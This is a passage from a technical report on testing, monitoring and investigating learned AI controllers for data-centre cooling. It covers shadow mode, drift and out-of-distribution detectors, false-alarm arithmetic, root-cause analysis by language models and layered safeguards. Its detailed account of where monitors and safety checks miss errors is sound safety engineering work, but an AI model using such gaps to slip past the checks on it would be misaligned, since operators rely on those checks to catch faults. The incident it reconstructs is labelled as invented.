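A test result can also go out of date when the plant changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCoPilot*, simulated 40 days of cooling in which the hall's specification, such as the number of servers in each rack or the temperature limit, changed twice. Ordinary learned controllers broke the temperature limits by up to 4 °C during the several days they took to retrain. The team's own system generates a new policy directly from the specification and kept violations near zero. It works only for specifications within the range it was trained on.

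### Real hardware, shadow mode and staged release

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control computers to a simulated plant. The computers receive simulated sensor signals, and their commands move simulated valves and pumps. Such a test can expose slow messages, wrong units and failed restarts, which a test of the policy alone would miss. It can still miss worn valves, bad wiring and faults that appear only at full scale. For example, the bug behind the 2019 Tokyo outage arose while the control system was exchanging data with equipment throughout the building, and a test bench would probably include only a few of those devices.

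Few published tests of this kind cover learned cooling controllers. The closest is a replay in *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) of a controller that sets chilled-water valves in a hotel. The team ran 60 days of records in two and a half days on the same type of small computer that serves the building. One version of the controller chose valve positions that differed from the existing controller's by 49 to 90 percentage points, so the team changed how the new controller learned. Another test found that 78 of 104 units were reporting "active" although the software was sending them no command. Replay tests the real software, memory and timing, but the recorded temperatures cannot respond to the new commands.

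The next step is shadow mode, in which the controller receives live data but its commands are only recorded. Ali and colleagues have run their controller this way on 104 of the hotel's cooling units since September 2026. Its recommended valve openings rose with room temperature, as they should. But the test also revealed two problems before the controller had moved any valves. On small units of a type it had never trained on, its recommendations kept jumping between fully open and fully closed. The fans of these units were also off in 23% of the readings, whereas fans in the training records were always on.

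It is harder to tell whether an unusual command is a mistake or an improvement. Ali and colleagues propose counting the cases where the learned controller's command differs from the existing controller's by at least five percentage points, and measuring how often the difference is in the direction that physics suggests. This would catch a controller that closes valves in hot rooms, but it wouldn't show whether opening them further was worth the energy.

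Shadow mode also hides errors that build up, because the old controller keeps returning the plant to familiar conditions. For example, if the old rules hold the water at 42 °F, BCOOLER in shadow mode might recommend 42.5 °F every five minutes, which looks harmless. If BCOOLER were in control, it would start each decision from its own last setting, and 12 such steps would take the water to 48 °F (8.9 °C) in an hour. Its filter should stop the rise before then, but the shadow record would not show whether the filter works.

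Operators therefore usually hand over control in stages, as Zhan and colleagues did with 4, then 6, then 11 cooling units. A small first stage limits the damage from a mistake, but it can also hide the mistake. In the simple model of cooling units that share a sensor, six units settle but seven produce swings that grow, so a successful trial with six does not show that seven will be stable. Mild weather during the first stages may also hide a mistake.

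The conditions for moving between stages matter as much as the stages. In Ali and colleagues' design, the software can leave shadow mode after five hours if it predicts comfort violations less than 40% of the time, and it returns to shadow mode if measured violations reach 60%. Those limits might be tolerable for hotel rooms, but a data hall would need far stricter ones. The team also plans to compare each nightly version of the controller with a fixed reference version. This is sensible because 30 nightly changes of one percentage point could each pass a comparison with the previous night and still add up to 30 points.

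### Checking readings and commands

Once the controller is running, the easiest things to check are its inputs. Luo and colleagues found missing data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and units that did not match those in the constraints. Automatic checks handled many of these problems, for example by filling a short gap with a recent reading. People found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or investigating why it had lost control of the plant.

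A range check rejects a water temperature of 90 °C, and a rate-of-change check rejects a jump of 10 °C in five minutes. Neither would detect a sensor that reads 1 °C low or drifts by a tenth of a degree a week. Comparing two sensors in the same pipe would reveal that they disagree, and a third can usually show which one is wrong, unless two share the same fault. Stuck sensors are hard to spot in a well-controlled plant because the real temperatures barely change.

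A bad reading can do lasting harm if the model learns from it. Ali and colleagues' temperature forecaster learns from every new reading, so the team limits how far one reading can change its weights. After three sudden spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C in the records, its forecasts returned to normal within one, five and nine readings. This limit would not stop a series of plausible but wrong readings from gradually skewing the forecasts.

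Other checks apply to the commands. Ali and colleagues limit each valve to a change of 10 percentage points per five-minute step. During the shadow trial, the average change was 5.6 points and the limit rarely came into play. If it suddenly began to apply at every step, that would be a useful warning in itself. A limit on each unit does not cover many units moving together, however. With 11 units, a change $\Delta a_i$ in each command and individual limits of 10 points, engineers might require both

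$$|\Delta a_i| \le 10 \quad\text{for every unit } i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{11}\Delta a_i\Big| \le 40$$

The second limit, an invented figure, would flag a decision to close all 11 valves by 8 points each, a total of 88, even though each change is within the limit for a single valve. It would not flag a decision that opened five valves and closed five others by the same amount, so engineers could also limit the sum of the absolute changes. Step limits cannot catch a slow mistake, because a valve moving 10 points every five minutes can go from fully open to fully closed in 50 minutes without breaking the rule. They can also flag a correct emergency response, which often involves large changes to many units.

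### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement among BCOOLER's ten networks cannot reveal an error that all ten share. Write the prediction of network $k$ as

$$f_k = y + b + \varepsilon_k$$

where $y$ is the true value, $b$ is the shared error and $\varepsilon_k$ is the error of that network alone. The difference between one network and the average of all ten is then

$$f_k - \bar f = \varepsilon_k - \bar\varepsilon$$

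The shared error $b$ has cancelled out, so the measured disagreement is the same whether $b$ is zero or ten degrees.

BCOOLER's networks are likely to share some errors because they all learn from the same records. Suppose a chiller's sensor has been reading 2 °F too high, so a setpoint of 46 °F has always produced water at 44 °F. A technician then recalibrates the sensor, and the same setpoint now produces water at 46 °F. All ten networks learned from the old records and still predict about 44 °F, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °F. The mean plus one standard deviation is 44.1 °F, which is below the limit of 45 °F, so the filter accepts a setting that will produce water 1 °F above the limit.

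Out-of-distribution detection takes a more direct approach and compares each new situation with the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

$$z = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

where $x$ is the new set of readings, $\mu$ is their average in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary and which ones vary together. Suppose that server load and pump speed normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $z$ is about 4. If the load is two above and the pump speed two below, $z$ is 80, though neither reading is unusual by itself. The method can therefore notice a busy hall with slow pumps, which separate range checks would miss.

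A check for unfamiliar conditions can raise an alarm when there is no danger and miss bad decisions made in familiar conditions. A detector fitted to the hotel's training records could have raised an alarm whenever a fan was off, which was 23% of the time on the small units. Early BCOOLER networks ignored their settings even on ordinary days, when a check on the inputs alone would have detected nothing unusual.

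Late readings are also hard to detect, because an old reading looks normal. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a learned controller for a simulated lunar lander. When they replaced current readings with ones up to ten steps old, even the best detector did only moderately better than chance. Software in a cooling plant can detect late readings more simply by checking their time stamps, provided the time stamps are correct.

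### Comparing predictions with what happened

A stronger check is to compare the plant's response with the model's prediction. BCOOLER forecasts the highest supply temperature over the next 15 minutes, so the software can compare that forecast with the measured value once the 15 minutes have passed. This comparison can reveal an error shared by all ten networks, which their disagreement would not show. It also detects many equipment faults, such as a stuck valve.

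Engineers need to know how large forecast errors normally are before they can set an alarm. Over three months of the hotel's records, Ali and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average of 0.37 °C for air handlers and 0.11 °C for the small units in rooms. An error of 1 °C would be fairly ordinary for an air handler but stand out for a small unit.

Small errors in the same direction can reveal a drift before any single error is large. The cumulative-sum method, which Mittag and colleagues include in their benchmark, adds them up:

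$$g_t = \max\big(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k\big)$$

The error at step $t$ is $e_t$, and $\nu$ is its normal average. The allowance $k$ stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The alarm sounds when $g_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. In the invented run below, $\nu$ is 0, $k$ is 0.2 °C and $h$ is 1 °C. The error, measured minus predicted temperature, starts to drift upwards at reading 4.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
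|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, °C | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Sum, °C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | **1.2** | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The sum passes 1 °C at reading 9, when the error is only 0.6 °C. An alarm triggered by a single error of 1 °C would sound at reading 13, 20 minutes later if readings come every five minutes. A lone error of 1.1 °C after a quiet period would set off that alarm but raise the sum only to 0.9 °C.

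If the error is constant at $\delta$, the cumulative sum takes about $h/(\delta-k)$ readings to reach the threshold. With the same settings, an error of 0.3 °C triggers the alarm after about ten readings, or 50 minutes, and an error of 0.2 °C never triggers it. A lower $k$ would catch smaller errors but let more noise accumulate. Engineers also need a second sum for errors in the other direction.

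Continual learning can make this check fail. If the forecaster learns from every reading, it gradually learns to predict the faulty behaviour, and the error shrinks although the fault remains. BCOOLER's daily retraining could hide a drift that lasts for weeks in the same way. One remedy is to compare the plant with a frozen copy of the model as well, but then cleaning a heat exchanger or adding servers would raise false alarms until someone updated the copy.

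Oscillations need a separate test because positive and negative errors partly cancel in the cumulative sum. A simple detector records the peak of each swing and checks whether the peaks alternate in direction and fail to shrink. In the earlier model, where four units acted on an old reading, the peaks were 1.0, −1.4 and 1.9 °C, each about 1.4 times the size of the last. The detector needs at least two or three peaks to make a reasonable judgement, so some swings always occur before it can identify an oscillation.

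The interval between readings limits which oscillations the detector can identify. Readings every five minutes cannot reliably show a cycle shorter than ten minutes, and a cycle of exactly five minutes would look like a constant temperature. A computing job that alternates between heavy and light work can also make temperatures swing. Comparing the swings with the racks' electrical power would help distinguish a changing load from a control problem, though the two can occur together.

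### What published tests have measured

Measured rates for detecting bad decisions by learned cooling controllers are not available, so the closest evidence comes from equipment faults and other control systems. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (Koitz-Hristov and Wotawa, 2026) collects published results for faults in chillers and air handlers.

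| Method | Faults detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 11–39% | 0–5% |
| Physical or logical models | 20–100% | 0–7% |
| Random forests (groups of decision trees) | 17–100% | about 0% |
| Neural networks | 17–100% | 2–13% |
| Language models as supplied | 13–59% | 10–27% |
| Language models with extra training | 98–100% | 0–2% |

The ranges are so wide that knowing the type of method barely helps predict how well a detector will work in a given plant. They combine results for different faults and data sets, and the figure for random forests is based on only one exact false-positive value. The results for language models with extra training are excellent but come from very few studies. All these detectors were also used to find faulty equipment, but a bad setpoint can occur even when every machine in the plant works.

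Mittag and colleagues give a fairer comparison because they tested every detector on the same nine faults. Their ranking score is the chance that a detector rates a faulty reading as more abnormal than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They report the false-positive rate at a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty readings, but measure delays at each detector's own threshold. They count a run without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps.

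| Detector | Ranking score | False-positive rate | Average delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a model that predicts the next state | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Patterns over a window of recent readings | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Rarity of the readings in the training data | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.72 | 64% | 132 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.50 | 81% | 146 |

The model that predicts the next state had the best ranking score and the longest delay in the table. Its alarm threshold was the highest score seen in normal validation data, so it rarely gave false alarms but often reacted late or not at all. Small faults were much harder to detect. When the researchers changed how strongly the lander responded, this detector's ranking score was 0.93 for a severe change and 0.61 for a slight one.

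In the lunar-landing test, the cumulative sum did no better than guessing, unlike in the example above. A landing is never steady, and even in normal runs the sum tended to rise towards the end. The method should work better for cooling at a constant load, especially if it tracks prediction errors instead of raw temperatures. Cooling loads also change, however, so this needs testing on plant data.

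Delay matters at least as much as the detection rate. *Onnes* (2026) tested a language model that monitored the simulated cooling of a quantum computer. The model detected the developing fault in all nine runs, with a median delay of 29.5 minutes. That might be fast enough for a slow leak, but not for a dense AI rack without coolant.

*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) counts a detector as having failed if it does not react within 40 milliseconds, even if it reacts later. It also notes that an average delay leaves out the faults the detector never found. A cooling test could use the same method, with a deadline based on how fast the hall or rack warms. The measured time should also include collecting the readings and sending a command, which that study leaves out.

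### Why most alarms would be false

A controller that makes one decision every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises about 105 false alarms. Suppose that two real faults occur and the detector catches both:

$$\frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{all alarms}} = \frac{2}{2+105} \approx 1.9\%$$

Fewer than one alarm in 50 is real, although the detector catches every fault and wrongly flags only one normal decision in a thousand. An operator who has checked dozens of false alarms has good reason to doubt the next alarm. A false-positive rate of 1%, which would be respectable among published results for chillers, would produce about 1,050 false alarms a year. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.002%.

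One remedy, called persistence, is to raise an alarm only after the detector flags several readings in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring two readings would cut them from 105 a year to about 0.1 and delay detection by five minutes. Requiring three would delay it by ten. But false alarms often have lasting causes, such as unusual weather or a miscalibrated sensor. If half of them continued to the next reading, requiring two would still leave about 53 a year, and fewer than 4% of alarms would be real.

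Persistence is more valuable when there are many sensors. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* considers 100,000 sensor channels that software tests once a second. To keep purely random false alarms to one every ten days, each test would need a threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations. A fault that shifted one sensor's readings by three standard deviations would cross that threshold about once in 13,000 readings, or roughly every three and a half hours. If the software first averaged 16 readings, random noise would fall to a quarter, and the same fault would be 12 standard deviations from normal and trigger the alarm within about 16 seconds. This assumes that the noise in successive readings is independent, so slow disturbances would reduce the benefit.

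The other remedy is to sound an alarm only when two detectors agree. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of decisions and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same decision about once in ten years. However, this misses more faults. If each detector independently catches 80% of faults, both will catch only 64%, and the alarm will be as late as the slower detector. Sounding an alarm when either detector flags a decision would catch 96% of faults, but with about 210 false alarms a year.

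Independence is hard to achieve because two detectors that use the same faulty sensor will often be wrong together. A better pair would use different evidence, such as the ensemble's disagreement and a heat balance calculated from electricity meters. A confidence threshold on a single detector can also be a form of agreement. In one run of *Onnes*, such a threshold cut false alarms from 11 to 1, and the strictest setting delayed detection by one polling interval, about half an hour. A different language model produced no false alarms to remove, so the threshold's benefit depended on the model.

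How long to wait before acting depends on how quickly the damage occurs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* recommends hard limits that act immediately for safety, persistence and rate-of-change rules to protect components, and comparisons across many sensors or machines for diagnosis and slow wear. In a cooling plant, waiting ten more minutes to confirm that a sensor is drifting by a tenth of a degree a week would do little harm, but if a rack has lost its coolant, even one more five-minute reading would come too late.

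## Reconstructing a cascade after the event

After a cascade, engineers have days instead of minutes to find out what went wrong, but much of the evidence may already be gone. They can use records to see which actions came before an outage, but to show that one of those actions caused it, they also need a model of the plant to work out what would have happened without that action.

### What the plant has to record

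A conventional sequence of operations always makes the same choice from the same readings, so an engineer with the readings and the rules can work out what it did. BCOOLER's decisions also depend on chance, even when it isn't exploring, because the search that Luo and colleagues designed draws its candidates partly at random. If an engineer repeats the search later, the candidates may not include the combination that BCOOLER chose. If BCOOLER was exploring among 10,000 candidates with similar scores, a repeat would pick the same one about once in 10,000 tries.

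Daily retraining also makes a cascade harder to reconstruct. Today's networks differ from those that made last Tuesday's decision, and retraining on last Tuesday's data would not reproduce the old networks exactly, because the starting weights are random.

*Deterministic replay* means running the controller again so that it makes exactly the same decision. Replay requires most of the records below, and the rest show what happened to the decision afterwards.

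| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings with synchronised time stamps | Engineers put events in the wrong order |
| Readings as the controller received them | A value that software filled in looks like a measurement |
| Model version, including its weights | The replay uses a different model |
| Candidate settings, predictions and scores | Engineers cannot see the alternatives |
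| Active constraints and their values | A choice looks free when a limit forced it |
| Random seed, and whether the controller was exploring | A random choice looks deliberate |
| Commands sent and commands executed | The controller gets the blame for a setting that the building management system changed |
| Operator actions | A manual change looks like the controller's |

The constraints need their own entry because some of BCOOLER's limits contain values that facility managers choose and may later change.

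Most of this takes little space to store. BCOOLER's ten networks have about 8 million weights, or 32 megabytes a day at four bytes each. The candidates take far more. Each has 12 settings, 25 predictions and 25 uncertainties, so 100,000 of them take up about 25 megabytes per decision and 7 gigabytes a day. Engineers can instead store the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, and regenerate the whole list from those few bytes. That works only with the same software, and different processors can round sums differently, which may be enough to swap two candidates with nearly equal scores. Saving the best hundred candidates as well would let engineers check whether a replay had gone wrong.

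The devices should also keep their own event logs. In Tokyo in 2019, operators got their information about the cooling equipment through the control system that had failed.

### An invented incident

The following invented incident takes place in the hall from the earlier lockout example, with 1 MW of heat, 10 cubic metres of chilled water and a six-minute chiller restart. The hall has two chillers, a controller like BCOOLER that acts every five minutes, and a protective device that stops the chillers from starting if the water is above 17 °C.

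| Event | Time | Alarm on screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The controller raises the water setpoint from 7 to 10 °C | 14:00:00 | none |
| 2. The controller, exploring, slows the chilled-water pumps | 14:10:00 | none |
| 3. Chiller 1 trips because of low flow | 14:10:40 | 14:11:30 |
| 4. Chiller 2 trips because of overload, and both begin to restart | 14:11:00 | 14:11:05 |
| 5. The water passes 17 °C | 14:15:54 | 14:16:00 |
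| 6. The chillers are ready to start, but the protective device blocks them | 14:17:00 | 14:17:00 |

Chiller 1 tripped first, but its alarm appears 25 seconds after chiller 2's because the building management system checks chiller 1 only once a minute. An operator reading the alarm list from the top would probably conclude that chiller 2 failed first and caused chiller 1 to fail. The controller's two decisions raised no alarm because both settings were within their limits.

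Engineers can use the corrected times to draw a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One chain runs from the slower pumps to chiller 1's trip, then to the overload and trip of chiller 2, and finally to the warming water. A separate arrow runs from the higher setpoint to the water temperature, because the water was already 3 °C warmer when the chillers stopped. Both paths lead to the blocked restart.

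Each causal link in the reconstruction needs evidence beyond the order of events. Low flow could have stopped both chillers separately, in which case chiller 1's trip did not cause chiller 2's. Chiller 2's log helps to rule this out because it records overload as the reason for the trip.

### Removing one action at a time

The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the state of 754 software faults so that different investigators could query the same evidence. Such a recording shows what the system did but not how it would have responded to another action, so replaying it alone cannot establish what caused the outcome.

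The same heat balance as before is enough for the invented incident. With the chillers off, the water warms by about 1.4 °C a minute, so engineers can work out how warm it is by the time the chillers are ready to restart.

| Action removed | Do the chillers trip? | Water at 14:17 | Can they run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 18.6 °C | no |
| Setpoint increase | yes | 15.6 °C | yes |
| Pump slowdown | no | 10 °C | yes |

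The cascade needed both the pump slowdown and the setpoint increase. Nothing would have tripped without the slowdown, and with the slowdown alone the hall would have lost its chillers for six minutes and then recovered. Investigators who stopped at the last command before the trip would tighten the limit on pump speed but leave the water warm, so the next voltage dip could lock the chillers out again.

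This calculation keeps the 14:10 command as it was, but a controller that had kept the water at 7 °C would have received different readings at 14:05 and 14:10 and might never have slowed the pumps. Engineers can therefore ask what the setpoint increase did with the later commands unchanged, or what would have happened if the controller had been free to respond. To answer the second question, they have to run the saved controller together with a simulator. They should use many random seeds, because the original seed would pick from a different list of candidates.

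The test can also miss a real cause. If a voltage dip would have stopped both chillers at 14:12 anyway, removing the pump slowdown might not have prevented the lockout, even though the slowdown tripped chiller 1. Checking each step in the chain, not just the final outcome, avoids this mistake.

Software can search for the decisive action. RACCER-Rewind, one of the four methods Gajcin and colleagues tested, looks for changes to a controller's past actions that would have led to a different decision. It is fast enough for an investigation, but like the other search methods, it needs a simulator.

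### When the simulator is wrong

A fairly small error in the simulator can reverse the conclusion. In the run without the setpoint increase, the chillers restart with only a minute to spare. If the loop held 8.6 cubic metres of water instead of the simulator's 10, the water would reach 17 °C in six minutes, and the chillers might be locked out even if the water started at 7 °C.

A probability is therefore better than a yes or no. If engineers' estimate of the water volume has a standard deviation of 10%, the chance of a lockout is about 8% without the setpoint increase and 99% with it. This is strong evidence that the increase caused the lockout, but the lockout might have happened anyway.

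Engineers can check part of the simulator against the real incident. If the simulator assumed 8.6 cubic metres of water, its simulation of the real events would end at 20.0 °C instead of the measured 18.6 °C, and they would notice the error. But they have no measurement of these chillers restarting in 15.6 °C water straight after an overload, because that never happened. If the chillers would have tripped again, the simulator's prediction of a successful restart is wrong, and even a perfect match with the real incident would not reveal it.

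Published tests often avoid this problem. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a chemical plant with 22 alarms and 11 protective functions, and gave language-model agents 20 fault scenarios to manage. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of them. In four scenarios where a condenser lost its cooling, an offline analysis found that none of the single actions evaluated would have kept the plant running. This finding is useful because it separates a bad decision from a hopeless situation. But the study's digital twin is an exact copy of the simulated plant, so the tests leave out simulator error. In a real investigation, the claim that no operator could have prevented an outage would be only as reliable as the simulator used to support it.

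### Alarm floods

The invented incident has four alarms, but a real one could have hundreds. The chemical engineering guide *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) defines an *alarm flood* as more alarms than an operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target for steady operation is about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess an alarm, act and see the result. The trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* reports that hundreds of alarms every ten minutes, lasting for hours, are common.

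In the 11 minutes before an explosion at a Texaco refinery, 275 alarms were active and 87% of them had high priority, according to *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021). The recommended share is 5%. According to the IChemE guide, one reason for such floods is that systems often raise alarms for both causes and effects, with similar priority. In the invented hall, every air handler and rack could raise a high-temperature alarm, and all of these alarms would be for effects.

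Repeated alerts make alert floods worse. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022) examines an industrial cloud system in which a single type of alert made up around 30% of the total every hour.

Statistical methods can greatly reduce the number of alarms in a flood. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites work on a three-day flood for which two main alarms would have been enough. The researchers compared alarms partly by transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one signal helps to predict another. This method finds alarms that carry the same information, but two alarms can also go off together because they share a cause that has no alarm. According to *Suppressing Spurious Causal Chains in Alarm-Triggered Alarm Phenomena*, sensors often cannot directly observe the underlying fault in an industrial plant. Methods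 for finding the first alarm in a group, the subject of *A First-Out Alarm Detection Method via Association Rule Mining and Correlation Analysis*, have the same limit. With uncorrected time stamps, the first alarm in the invented incident would be chiller 2's overload.

### Finding the cause automatically

Root-cause analysis software is meant to find the fault that started an incident. One approach is to learn a causal graph from data, as *LMT* (2026) does with alarm messages from a simulated chemical process. The resulting graph runs from the feed through the reactor and distillation column to the safety interlocks. That order makes physical sense, but an arrow in the graph means only that one group of alarms tends to come before another. Engineers could instead write the causal model by hand, but *MATERO-RCA* (2026) points out that this is difficult for industrial plants, where the same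 command can have different effects in different states and several causes can combine to trigger one alarm.

Learning the graph from a short record can work badly. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tried four causal-discovery methods on OpenRCA, a public collection of software failures. All four put the faulty component in their top three less often than a simple rule that picked the largest anomalies did. This is partly because the data has one reading a minute, so a fast effect appears at the same moment as its cause. The methods would do worse still on data from a cooling plant that records every five minutes. In the invented incident, the pump command and both trips fall within a single five-minute interval.

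Gopal and Krishnan also found that looking for the earliest anomaly can make diagnosis worse. They gave a language model a five-step procedure that favoured the component whose trouble began first, and it solved 11 of 78 cases. When they deleted only that rule, it solved 19, and its typical error in timing the fault fell from 700 seconds to 34. They suspect that the first readings in each record were often still abnormal from the previous fault. This was one run on one system, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Readings from a plant that is still settling after a change of controller could mislead an investigator in the same way.

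### Language models as investigators

Accuracy on software incidents has risen quickly. When OpenRCA appeared, the best model solved about 11% of its 335 failures, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since compared many methods on 90 incidents from eight collections. Some of the language models followed steps that researchers had set in advance, and others chose what to examine. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested language models on a simulated chemical plant, which is closer to a cooling system than software is.

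| Source | Task | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Name the faulty software component | Statistical and causal methods | 6–39% |
| | | Language models with a designed investigation | 16–53% |
| | | Language models free to investigate | 65–77% |
| Wang and colleagues | Name the component and the type of fault | Best language model on each of two systems | 78% and 68% |
| Gopal and Krishnan | Give the component, fault type or start time, as asked | Language model with rules from past incidents | 36% |
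| Kim | Choose among six plant faults | Language models alone | 65% |
| | | Specialist statistical model alone | 83% |
| | | Language models shown the specialist's answer | 77% |

The percentages in this table come from tasks of different difficulty, so results are comparable only within a study. Bi and colleagues' figures are averages over three mid-priced models. Stronger models reached up to 87% when allowed to investigate freely. Fixed procedures did worse because they could skip the decisive evidence, such as a log line showing that one service had refused another's connection.

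A model can diagnose a failure correctly without collecting the evidence to confirm it. Wang and colleagues listed the facts needed to confirm each diagnosis and checked whether the model had collected them. On one system, GPT-5, now an older model, was right in 68% of cases, but in 33% of all cases it was right without complete evidence. About half of its correct diagnoses were therefore partly guesses. Such diagnoses would be a poor basis for changing a plant after a cooling incident.

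Kim's results suggest caution about letting a language model make the final diagnosis when a specialist tool is more accurate. The language models improved when given the tool's diagnosis, but they were still less accurate than the tool alone. In 295 cases the tool was right and the language model was initially wrong, and in 140 of these the model failed to adopt the right answer. Taking the right answer whenever either of them had it would have scored 93%, so the language models correctly diagnose some cases that the tool misses. Anyone buying such a system should compare it with the specialist tool alone.

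Operators already use language models this way. NVIDIA (2026) describes agents that investigate failures across its own computing clusters, but gives no accuracy figures. It recommends read-only investigation to build trust, and staff can track every action the agents take.

### From software to cooling plants

The software results probably overstate how well the same methods would work on a cooling cascade. Bi and colleagues excluded incidents that had several faults, left no evidence they could find, or lacked a clean period beforehand. These rules are reasonable for a benchmark, but the first might exclude the invented incident, which needed two bad decisions. Software also tends to leave more explicit clues, such as a log entry identifying the service that refused a connection, whereas a warm pipe provides only a temperature reading. GPT-5 did badly when clues were less direct. On one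 of Wang and colleagues' systems, it solved 88% of the easy faults but none of the hard ones, which mostly involved poor system performance.

An automated investigator can look better than it is when tested on written incident reports. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected reports from five cloud services and had to remove sentences that gave away the cause, because engineers had written the reports after solving the problem. Many other reports were useless because they only announced that the problem was over.

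Knowledge of one kind of cooling equipment may not transfer to another either. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) warns that language models whose reference data covers chillers and air handlers may give plausible but physically wrong explanations of heat-pump faults. Such models could well make similar errors about the coolant loops of AI racks.

Engineers can check an explanation of a physical plant's failure against conservation of energy, but they have no comparable law for software errors. If a language model attributes the cascade to a failed chiller, but the water warmed at only half the rate expected from the heat load, an engineer can reject the explanation with a simple calculation.

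The benchmarks also leave out the most important case here, a cascade that starts with decisions by a controller working as designed. Their correct answers are broken components or process faults, but the first two events in the invented incident were decisions of this kind. An investigator that searches only for broken equipment would stop at chiller 1 and miss them.

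## Limiting what the controller can do

Both of the controller's decisions in the invented incident were within their limits, so engineers would probably tighten those limits afterwards. Tighter limits help only if something enforces them even when the controller is wrong. The plant also has to keep cooling the servers after a command is blocked or the controller is switched off.

### Google's eight mechanisms

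Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms meant to keep Google's controller safe in 2018. The table lists them in order from the neural networks outward to the operator.

| Mechanism | Must the learned model be right? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates, which remove low-confidence actions | Yes | Networks that disagree when they are wrong |
| Two-layer verification, first in the cloud and then on site | Partly in the cloud, probably not on site | Correct limits |
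| Constant communication between the cloud and the site | No | A working network |
| Continuous monitoring for broken constraints | No | Correct sensors |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | No | A plant that can still recover |
| Smooth transfer during a failover | No | Enough time |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | No | Rules that suit the plant's current state |
| Human override | No | An alert, practised operator |

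The cloud layer of the verification depends on the model only for its limits on predictions. Its limits on commands work even if the networks are useless. The site's control system then checks each command against its own constraints. Gamble and Gao do not describe those constraints, but if they are fixed limits on commands, they do not need the model either.

The other six mechanisms would still work if the model were badly wrong, but most of them act late. The failover, for example, starts after the controller has violated a constraint. Until then, the plant depends on the model, the limits on commands and an operator noticing something odd.

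Gamble and Gao do not report how often any mechanism was triggered, or what the "neutral state" is. The choice of neutral state matters because in Tokyo the intended default was maximum cooling, but some equipment shut down instead. Interlocks are not on the list, perhaps because they are part of the chillers and pumps rather than the control system.

### Constraints that leave no permitted action

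The innermost limits, the constraints inside the controller, can fail by being too strict. On some control cycles, BCOOLER produced no settings, which Luo and colleagues traced to conflicting constraints. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation broke a limit, but they found it very hard to list every limit in advance, and the values they picked interacted unexpectedly.

A small change to one limit can make it impossible to satisfy them all, even if each limit still looks reasonable. Suppose that chilled water must be at least 6 °C, tower water must be at most 17 °C, and the tower water must be at least 11 °C warmer than the chilled water. The only combination that satisfies all three limits is chilled water at 6 °C and tower water at 17 °C. If a manager raises the minimum for chilled water to 7 °C, no combination does.

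Control returned to the conventional rules when BCOOLER had no permitted action or broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. Trane or Luo and colleagues could also switch BCOOLER off manually if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Trane then had to flip a switch in the building management system before BCOOLER could resume.

Giving up control is sensible when limits contradict each other, because the controller would otherwise have to break one without any information about which matters least. But this means that a clerical error makes the controller give up control just as a real emergency would. Engineers can find many of the clerical errors beforehand by checking that the limits permit at least one combination of settings in every recorded hour, and by repeating the check whenever a manager changes a value. They can also rank the limits, so that the controller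 breaks one meant to reduce wear before one that protects the servers. Luo and colleagues instead removed the conflicts case by case, relaxing some limits, and describe the work as time-consuming.

### Correcting a command before it reaches the plant

A safety filter can alter a bad command instead of rejecting it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) proposed a filter that takes three lines of code and works with any controller whose commands vary continuously, learned or not. Such a filter makes the smallest change that keeps the prediction within its limit:

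$$\min_{a'}\;\tfrac12\lVert a'-a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat T(a')\le T_{\max}$$

Here $a$ is the learned controller's command, $a'$ is the corrected one, and $\hat T$ is the temperature that a model predicts.

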